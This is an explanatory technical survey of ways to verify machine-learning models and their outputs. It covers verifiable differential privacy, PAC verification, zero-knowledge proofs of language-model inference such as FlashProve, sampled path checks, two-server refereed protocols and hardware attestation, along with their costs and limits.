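DP-SGD, the standard procedure for differentially private training, limits each record's influence and adds random noise. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), verifiable differential privacy aims to provide publicly checkable evidence that the developer followed the claimed procedure. Confidential-DPproof, by Shamsabadi and colleagues, provides evidence of this kind. As *PAC to the Future* (2026) explains, it lets an auditor confirm that the developer trained with the promised guarantee, without seeing the model or the data. Because the circuit for such training is very large, the system relies on interactive proofs that exchange a great deal of data, as *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) notes.

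Proving that the developer added noise is difficult, because a developer that chose its own noise could pick values close to zero, and an auditor that knew the noise could subtract it. The two can instead generate the noise together. The developer commits to a secret number, say 40, the auditor replies with a random number, say 70, and the seed for the noise is their sum modulo 97, which is 13. If the auditor's number is random, so is the seed, and the auditor never learns the seed. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) defines this requirement formally, but its definition lets a cheating party abort. A developer that dislikes its noise could therefore stop and start again, so the auditor has to count aborted runs too.

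A proof that every training step was performed correctly does not establish the assumption behind the privacy guarantee, which is that each person has only one record. DP-SGD limits the influence of a single record. If a borrower has k records in the training data, the factor e^ε in the definition becomes e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, a result that would occur 10% of the time without the borrower can occur up to about 11% of the time if the borrower has one loan in the data, and up to 74% of the time if they have 20. The proof is equally valid in both cases. Luck and colleagues show that a developer who controls the data can break the assumption deliberately and still obtain a certificate for far more privacy than the model provides.

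Drawing a fresh audit set does not solve this problem, because the claim concerns training data that the developer chose. An auditor could try to detect individual training records from the model's outputs, but such tests take a lot of computation, and if one fails, a better one might still succeed. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person sign their record with their own key, and that the developer prove that no key appears twice. They leave open how to do this efficiently and whether it would stop other kinds of forged data. Somebody would also have to ensure that each person has only one key.

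### What interactive proofs for learning can verify

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, had already described the gap between a correct computation and a good model. A proof of the computation does not rule out skewed data, and even correct training on good data can produce a poor model. The researchers therefore proposed PAC verification, named after "probably approximately correct" learning, in which the verifier has some random samples of its own and questions an untrusted prover. With high probability, it must accept an honest prover's model and reject any model that does not satisfy

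true error ≤ lowest true error in the class + ε,

where the class is a fixed set of possible models.

If some model in the class makes no errors, the verifier only has to estimate the proposed model's error, which takes about 1/ε² samples however large the class is. Otherwise, the verifier also needs to know the error of the best model in the class. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a model that errs 15% of the time could be remarkably good for its class or very poor.

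The number of samples the verifier needs depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For straight-line rules on two inputs, like the lender's, d is 3. Shafer (2026) summarizes the main bounds in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*. Every class requires at least on the order of √d/ε² samples, and for some classes √d/ε^2.5 is enough. In the protocol that achieves the second bound, the prover sends a simplified description of the population, and the verifier tests whether its own samples fit. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) finds that PAC verification in general is closely related to this kind of test. Learning the best model without help takes on the order of d/ε² samples. Verification can take far fewer, but Goldwasser and colleagues found a class for which it takes almost as many.

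These results affect how a regulator should word a rule, because a fixed limit such as "at most 25% errors" takes far fewer samples to check than a requirement that a model be "as accurate as any model of this type could be". The fixed limit takes about 10,000 samples. The other requirement takes √d/ε² samples, ignoring constant factors, which is 2.5 million when d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.02.

In all these protocols, one verifier draws samples from one population, but a rural credit union's applicants may differ from the ones the regulator sampled. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, propose a certificate that any user can check against a small sample of their own. If the check succeeds, the result is very likely to be valid for that user's population, even if the developer used data from a different one. They consider algorithms that make k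 queries to the data, each of which may depend on earlier answers. Running such an algorithm takes a number of samples that grows roughly with √k, but checking the certificate takes a number that grows only with log k. Checking needs fewer samples because the certificate lists all the answers in advance, which fixes the queries before the user's data are examined. This provides the same independence from the sample as commit-sample-prove. However, the developer has to publish the model with the certificate, so this approach does not suit a lender that wants to keep its weights secret.

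### The cost of fresh, representative data

Luck and colleagues acknowledge that large audit sets are difficult to collect, and their protocol needs a new one for every audit. If an expert charged $5 to decide each case, an audit set of 10,000 people would cost $50,000, and one of 87,500 would cost $437,500. For a small model, generating the proof would add little to this cost. At the 0.74 seconds per decision that ZKMLOps needed for its credit model, proving 10,000 decisions would take about two hours on a desktop computer.

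A regulator cannot always get a representative sample, however much it spends. It can take years to find out whether a borrower repays, and applicants whom every lender turned down have no loan to repay. If the regulator samples only people with a known repayment record, the guarantee covers that group and not applicants in general. The guarantee also stops applying when the population changes, for example in a recession.

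Auditing a model on its real queries, as OATH does, provides fresh and representative data, but the auditor discovers a violation only after the model has been used on real people. A developer could also try to avoid the need for new data by proving that the trained model has a property that tends to accompany good performance on new cases. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) uses sharpness, which is roughly how quickly a model's error rises when its weights change slightly. Its certificate is relative to a committed training set that the auditor must already know is authentic, and the paper's threat model excludes forged data.

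Sampling may be impractical for very rare failures. Suppose a rule allows a model to give a dangerous answer at most once in a million requests. If the auditor finds no dangerous answers in 10,000 random requests, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. To show with the same confidence that the model meets the rule, the auditor would need about three million random requests with no dangerous answers.

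## What working systems prove and which property cheaper checks give up

The lender needs to prove a test result. FlashProve, which Anthropic released as open-source software in November 2026, proves a narrower claim about a far larger model, namely that an output came from the language model behind a published commitment. If the developer is willing to reveal each answer, an auditor can collect these proofs for a whole audit set and count the errors itself, without needing a proof of the error rate. FlashProve is a research prototype, and *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's description of the work as "intermediate progress".

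### One commitment, then a proof for each request

Before it serves anyone, the provider encodes the model's weights and publishes a commitment to them. This took about 39 minutes for the model that Anthropic tested. A client downloads about 6.5 MB once for each commitment (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

For each request, the provider records the intermediate results of operations such as matrix multiplication and rounding, and proves that each step used the committed weights and was calculated correctly. The client can check the proof with only the commitment, the prompt and the output. The weights and intermediate results stay secret, but the model's architecture is public.

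The provider sends the response first and makes the proof afterwards on separate hardware, which keeps the service fast. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese report, points out that a user may act on a tampered response before the proof arrives. A failed proof also can't recover secrets that an attacker has already leaked through a response. A lender could reduce the risk of acting on a tampered response by treating every denial as provisional until its proof has passed.

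Waiting until the response is complete also makes proving easier. A language model has to generate text one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Once the text exists, a single pass through the model gives the next-token scores at every position, so the prover doesn't have to repeat the token-by-token generation.

### A test with 400 billion parameters

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. In each expert layer, a router sends each token to one of 128 experts, and one further expert handles every token. Only about 17 billion parameters are therefore active for any token, and FlashProve proves only the calculations that use them, which saves about 96% of the work. The proof must also show that the router picked the right expert, since a provider could otherwise choose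 whichever expert gave the answer it wanted. The proof shows this without revealing which expert ran.

The prover used 24 CPU cores and one Nvidia H100, a GPU with 80 GB of memory. The weights take up about 232 GB, so the software keeps them in the computer's main memory and loads them onto the GPU one part at a time.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests proved together | 24, of 1,024 tokens each |
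| Time for the whole batch | about 223 seconds |
| Proving speed | about 110 tokens per second |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check one proof | about 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | about 70 to 95 times |

Batching accounts for much of the speed. A single request takes about 58 seconds, so 24 requests would take 23 minutes one after another. Together they take less than four minutes because they share the data for checking the weights. Larger batches help only a little more. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 123 tokens per second for a batch of 64, a setting that the software's guide marks as unreliable on 80 GB cards.

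To compare proving with ordinary inference, the team ran an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as processing the same requests, or 94 times at the heaviest load. The 72-fold figure refers to prefill, the stage in which a model processes its input. A service that generates long responses also uses GPU time to generate them, so proving would increase its total GPU time by a smaller multiple.

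An audit would cost little. The accuracy audit in the previous section needed a sample of 10,000 people. If each case filled the 1,024 tokens, one H100 could make all the proofs in about 26 hours, for roughly $80 at a rental price of $3 an hour. The proofs would take up 188 GB. Checking them one at a time would take two days, but one thread can check a proof almost as fast as 24 threads can, so a machine with enough memory could check 24 proofs at once and finish in about two and a half hours.

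### Which words a proof covers

In the main test, each proof showed only that the first output token had the highest score of all the committed model's options. The figure of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the window, including the prompt. A provider could attach such a proof to a reply of several paragraphs after taking only the first token from the committed model and having a cheaper model write everything else. The proof would still be valid, because the rest of the reply is not part of the statement being proved.

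The team also made proofs that check every token of the reply, and 孙 reports that this took no measurable extra time. This is expected if a single pass produces the scores at all positions. The speed was about 39 tokens per second, counting only the reply tokens that were checked. An auditor still has to make sure that the statement being proved requires every reply token to be checked.

A provider can also only prove exchanges in which the prompt and reply together have at most 1,024 tokens, which is too short for a long contract or for an AI agent that works for hours. The test used a whole-number version of Maverick, made from publicly available 4-bit weights, so a provider would have to serve that same version.

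The last limit is that FlashProve's check assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the token with the highest score. Chat services often draw the next token at random instead, giving higher-scoring tokens a better chance. An honest reply from such a service would soon include a token that was not the top choice, and the check would reject it. Proving such a reply would require a statement that includes the rule for drawing tokens and fixes the source of randomness.

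Even within these limits, the proofs have uses besides detecting a swapped model. A developer could show that a particular model had examined a software change for at least a million tokens without reporting a flaw. At the current window size, this would take about a thousand proofs and two and a half hours on one H100. A regulator that wanted chips to run existing models, not train stronger ones, could ask for proofs of all inference over a given period. These would show that the declared work took place, but they would not rule out that the company was training another model at the same time.

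### The three properties in Lean

Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve. Constantin reports that Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so the team wrote the main security guarantees as proofs in Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof and rejects the proof if a step doesn't follow. The definitions and reasoning must be written in Lean's formal language.

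The proofs contain far more reasoning than a person could check. According to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026), the protocol paper has 114 pages, and Lean files make up about 95% of the published repository, or nearly 400 MB. People specified six top-level statements, which cover completeness, knowledge soundness and zero-knowledge. Lean checked every step from the basic definitions to those statements, so a reader who trusts Lean can skip the proofs and focus on what the statements mean.

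To assess a knowledge soundness claim, a reader has to check what the extractor recovers in the formal version of the theorem, how large the knowledge error is, and what the theorem assumes about the hash function.

A machine-checked theorem can be true but of little use. A completeness theorem might apply only to models whose intermediate values stay below some limit, which real models might regularly exceed. A soundness theorem can't reveal that a relation is under-constrained. If the formal definition of the lender's rule also lacked the range check, Lean would confirm only that the proof system is sound for the faulty rule.

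Designers who use Lean must also state exactly which kind of zero-knowledge their protocol has. If the protocol never used 0 as a mask, Lean would reject a proof that it was perfectly zero-knowledge, but the designers could still prove that it was statistically zero-knowledge. If their simulator worked only with an honest verifier, they would have to state that condition in the theorem.

*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes formal work of this kind at Succinct, a company that develops proof systems. Succinct designed VEIL to add zero-knowledge to certain hash-based systems, and it increases the prover's work by only about 3%. VEIL's security rests on thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments, and Dalal used Claude to write the main theorems and their proofs in Lean. Dalal considers the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but no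 substitute for a thorough review by other experts. Lean checks the reasoning, and a reviewer can also judge whether the assumptions and definitions are the right ones.

The 3% figure also suggests that, in a system like this, nearly all the work of producing a compliance proof goes into proving that the calculation is correct. Hiding the witness adds so little that a developer who wants proofs that take much less work has to give up some soundness rather than secrecy.

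Much of the formal work is the same from one system to the next. ArkLib, an open-source Lean library for cryptographic proof systems, is meant for building protocols from smaller parts. Once someone has proved that a part such as sum-check is complete and sound, others can reuse the result.

### The gap between the theorem and the program

FlashProve exists as a paper, a Lean version of the protocol, and the code that runs. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the three agree. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand, and the repository includes an interactive tool to help.

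The team narrowed the gap on the auditor's side by supplying two verifiers. One is a fast C++ program for everyday use. The other is slow, but it is written in Lean and proven to accept only statements covered by the soundness guarantee. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof.

Agreement in tests is reassuring, but tests can miss a serious fault. Suppose a verifier should look up 200 random positions in the committed data, each adding half a bit of security, but a typo reduces the number to 20. Every honest proof would still pass, but a forged proof would have about one chance in a thousand of passing instead of one in 2^100. Testers would notice only if they tried forged proofs of the right kind. An auditor can protect itself by using the fast verifier for routine work and also running the Lean verifier when a lot depends on the result.

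None of the prover's code has been formally verified. This doesn't weaken soundness, which has to hold against any prover, including one written to cheat. But the completeness and zero-knowledge theorems assume a prover that follows the protocol. A bug in the code could prevent an honest provider from proving its responses, or could make the prover reuse a mask and reveal something about the weights. The provider bears most of this risk and is best placed to inspect the code.

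### Other systems and how fast the cost is falling

A few years ago, proofs for language models of useful size were far too slow to be practical. zkLLM (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove one inference with a model of up to 13 billion parameters. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposed a faster framework, but Gailly and colleagues, who developed DeepProve, describe it as a partial implementation that covers a single token.

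DeepProve covers every token of a response. It checks the finished text, which avoids copying the whole writing process into a circuit. Such a copy would require either a circuit whose size grows with the square of the text's length or a computationally intensive imitation of computer memory. Gailly and colleagues report that DeepProve is 20 to 60 times as fast as earlier systems, with no significant loss of accuracy. When they divided the work among several machines, the speed rose to 1,855 tokens per minute, or about 31 per second. The models they tested, GPT-2 and Gemma 3, are much smaller than Maverick.

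The only earlier proof for Maverick came from VerInf, an open-source system. On a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer, VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens and produced a 93.6 GB proof, which took even longer to check. FlashProve's proofs are about 5,000 times smaller. It is also faster, partly because it ran on better hardware. The two systems did not prove exactly the same task, so these comparisons are inexact.

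noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reviews Attestable, a commercial system whose makers have published early results for Gemma 4 31B on one H100. It can handle sequences of about 16,000 tokens, sixteen times FlashProve's limit, and at the published speed a sequence of that length would take about five minutes.

| System | Model | Proving speed | Time to check a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
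| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.02 tokens per second | 17.7 hours |
| DeepProve, not distributed | GPT-2 | 2.9 tokens per second | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| DeepProve, not distributed | Gemma 3 | 1.4 tokens per second | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 to 77 tokens per second | 0.16 to 0.65 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 110 tokens per second | 17 seconds |

Attestable appears to be the easiest for an auditor to use, since its proofs are also smaller, at 4 to 8 MB. But as noze notes, its makers have not named the proof system or published the size of its field. Without these details, an auditor can't calculate the soundness error, so the quick check is weak evidence. FlashProve, by contrast, gives the full protocol and a target of 128 bits.

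Proofs can also stay the same size however long the calculation is. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* does this with recursion. The prover makes proofs for parts of the calculation, then proves that it has checked those proofs, and repeats this step until one short proof remains. The method needs no trusted setup, and the paper uses it to build ZK-DeepSeek, a provable version of a DeepSeek language model.

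*AViD Workshop 2026*, an overview of a research meeting on verification, includes a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen on how several groups have narrowed the gap between inference and proof over the past two years. The overview describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. Proving a response still takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of generating it, so few providers would prove every response today.

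### Proving a random selection

A provider could instead prove a small share of its responses, which the auditor would choose after the provider has sent them. FlashProve suits this because it generates proofs after the model has responded. Proving one response in a thousand would add about 7% to 9% to the GPU time for reading requests.

If a provider used a cheaper model for 1% of a million responses, and the auditor picked a thousand at random, about ten of those would come from the cheaper model. The provider would escape detection with probability 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. Each proof would still be as sound as before and reveal as little. But a provider that falsified only one response in the million would escape detection 99.9% of the time, so the method protects customers as a group much better than a single applicant. Here too, the auditor has to count a missing proof as a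 failure.

### Following one path through the network

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, reduce the work for each response by checking only a small part of the calculation. Proving takes milliseconds instead of the minutes needed for full proofs, but the proofs are somewhat larger. In March 2026, they wrote that full proofs for such models still appeared infeasible. FlashProve has since weakened that argument, but its overhead is still far above the near-zero level they want for everyday use.

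The server first runs the model and commits to every intermediate value with a Merkle tree. It builds the tree by hashing each value, then hashing those hashes in pairs until only one remains. It can later reveal one value out of a million by sending that value and about 20 hashes, and it can't change the value without changing the final hash.

The client then picks one of the network's output values at random. The server reveals it, along with all the values that feed into it from the layer before. The client checks that

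a_j = φ(sum of w_ij · a_i),

where a_j is the chosen value, the a_i are the values that feed into it, the w_ij are the model's true weights, and φ is the fixed function that the network applies to each sum. Next, the client picks one of the a_i at random and checks it in the same way. It continues backwards through the layers until it reaches the input, which it already knows.

Checking isolated values at random works badly, though it would be simpler. In the team's experiments, the values of two different models tended to differ noticeably only in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass. A path always includes the late layers and connects the output to the real input.

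### What the sampled check gives up

The server reveals weights and intermediate values, so the protocol is not zero-knowledge. The lender's model has only one calculated value, the score, so a single check would reveal 3, −2 and −1, which is the whole model. Each check reveals a smaller share of a larger network. In a network with ten layers of 1,000 values each, one path reveals the 1,000 weights behind one value in every layer, or 0.1% of the total. After 1,000 queries with independent paths, clients who pooled their results would have about 63% of the weights. Anchuri and colleagues suggest ways to add zero-knowledge and expect the result to remain much faster than a full proof.

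The protocol's soundness guarantee is also narrower. Full soundness would mean that no cheating strategy could make the client accept an output other than the promised model's, except with a tiny probability. Anchuri and colleagues formally aim for other-model soundness, which covers only cheating in which the server runs a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the promised one's. The client must detect this substitution with high probability.

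This guarantee covers a provider that saves money by serving a much weaker model, but not one that runs the right model and then alters a few values to change the answer. It also doesn't cover a substitute that behaves almost identically to the right model. If the lender changes its constant from −1 to −2, only applicants whose original score was exactly zero get a different decision. The new model breaks the regulator's rule, but the two models might well be too similar for the guarantee to apply.

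The evidence for the narrower guarantee is partly experimental. The guarantee depends on different models producing clearly different intermediate values, a property the researchers call trace separation. In tests on ResNet-18 image classifiers and the language model Llama-2-7B, the check always distinguished models that behaved very differently. The researchers also tried to forge intermediate values, for example by adjusting them step by step to fit a false output and by swapping the scores of two outputs, but none of these attacks worked. These results make the method credible against ordinary fraud, but they can't rule out a cleverer attack.

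### How repeated queries help

A check that usually misses a particular kind of cheating can still be useful if the client repeats it often enough. In a classifier with 20 outputs, for example, a server could compute everything correctly and then falsify one output. A path that starts at a random output would catch this in only 5% of queries. If the server did the same in 100 queries and the client chose its paths independently, the probability of catching it at least once would be

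1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

The calculation assumes that the server cheats every time. If it cheats in only ten of the 100 queries, the probability of catching it falls to about 40%, and if it cheats only once, on the one decision that matters, to 5%. To reduce the server's chance of escaping detection in a single query to 2^−100, the client would have to check about 1,350 paths.

The client also has to choose each path itself, after the server commits to its values. If the server derived the path from a hash instead, it could retry privately until it avoided detection, and with a 95% chance of doing so each time, it would rarely need a second attempt.

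Fines can deter cheating even when the detection rate is low. If cheating saves a provider one cent per query and the client catches it 5% of the time, a fine of more than 20 cents per detected case makes cheating unprofitable on average. This works for a company that wants to save on computing, but less well for a lender with a strong reason to reject one particular applicant, because the fine would have to exceed 20 times what that rejection is worth to the lender.

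### Two servers and a referee

Anchuri and colleagues also present a protocol that needs no proof unless two servers disagree. Both servers run the same model on the same input, and the client assumes that at least one is honest. The client accepts the answer if both servers return the same one. Otherwise, a referee has to find out which answer is wrong without repeating the whole calculation.

The servers agree on the input and disagree on the output, so their calculations must first differ at some step. The referee asks both for their state at the halfway point. If the states match, the calculations first differ in the second half; otherwise, they first differ in the first half. Each question halves the range, so a calculation with a trillion steps takes about 40 questions. The referee then performs the disputed step itself and sees which server was wrong. Some systems for processing Ethereum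 transactions settle disputes this way.

This takes little more compute than running the model twice, compared with about 72 times the GPU time for a full proof. But the soundness error is zero only while the assumption about the servers holds. If the lender secretly controls both, it can make them return the same wrong answer, and no dispute will arise. Both servers also need the weights, so a developer with a secret model would have to give a copy to an independent company. The servers' arithmetic must match to the last bit, or the referee may trace a dispute to a harmless rounding difference.

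Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues deal with rounding in Token-DiFR, a related method that compares a provider's tokens with the predictions of a trusted reference run. Honest reruns often differ, so the auditor must decide how much disagreement to tolerate. A strict limit would reject some honest providers, while a loose one would let some small changes to the model pass. The auditor must also trust whoever does the reference run, and that party needs the model's weights.

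### Trusting the chip

Hardware attestation lets an auditor check which program and model are running without a second server or a long proof. It relies on a chip that contains a secret key from the manufacturer. When a program starts inside the chip's protected area, the chip hashes the program and signs the hash. If the program also hashes the model's weights and has the chip sign that hash, the auditor can use the manufacturer's public key to check both the program and the model.

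Completeness and secrecy then require little extra computation. The model can run in its usual floating-point arithmetic at close to its normal speed, and the weights stay encrypted outside the protected area. The auditor can check the short signature in a fraction of a second.

The soundness of hardware attestation depends on the manufacturer and on the chip's resistance to attack. The auditor has to trust that the manufacturer kept no copy of the chip's key, designed the protected area correctly and certifies only genuine chips. A few companies supply nearly all the suitable hardware, which makes attestation awkward to use in agreements between countries that distrust each other's suppliers.

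An auditor can't express this trust as a number of bits. If the lender extracts the key from its chip, it can sign a report for any model and deceive the auditor with probability 1. A lender that owns the machine can open it and work on the chip for months without anyone noticing. An auditor that relies on attestation therefore has good reason to require that the machine be kept in a building the lender doesn't control.
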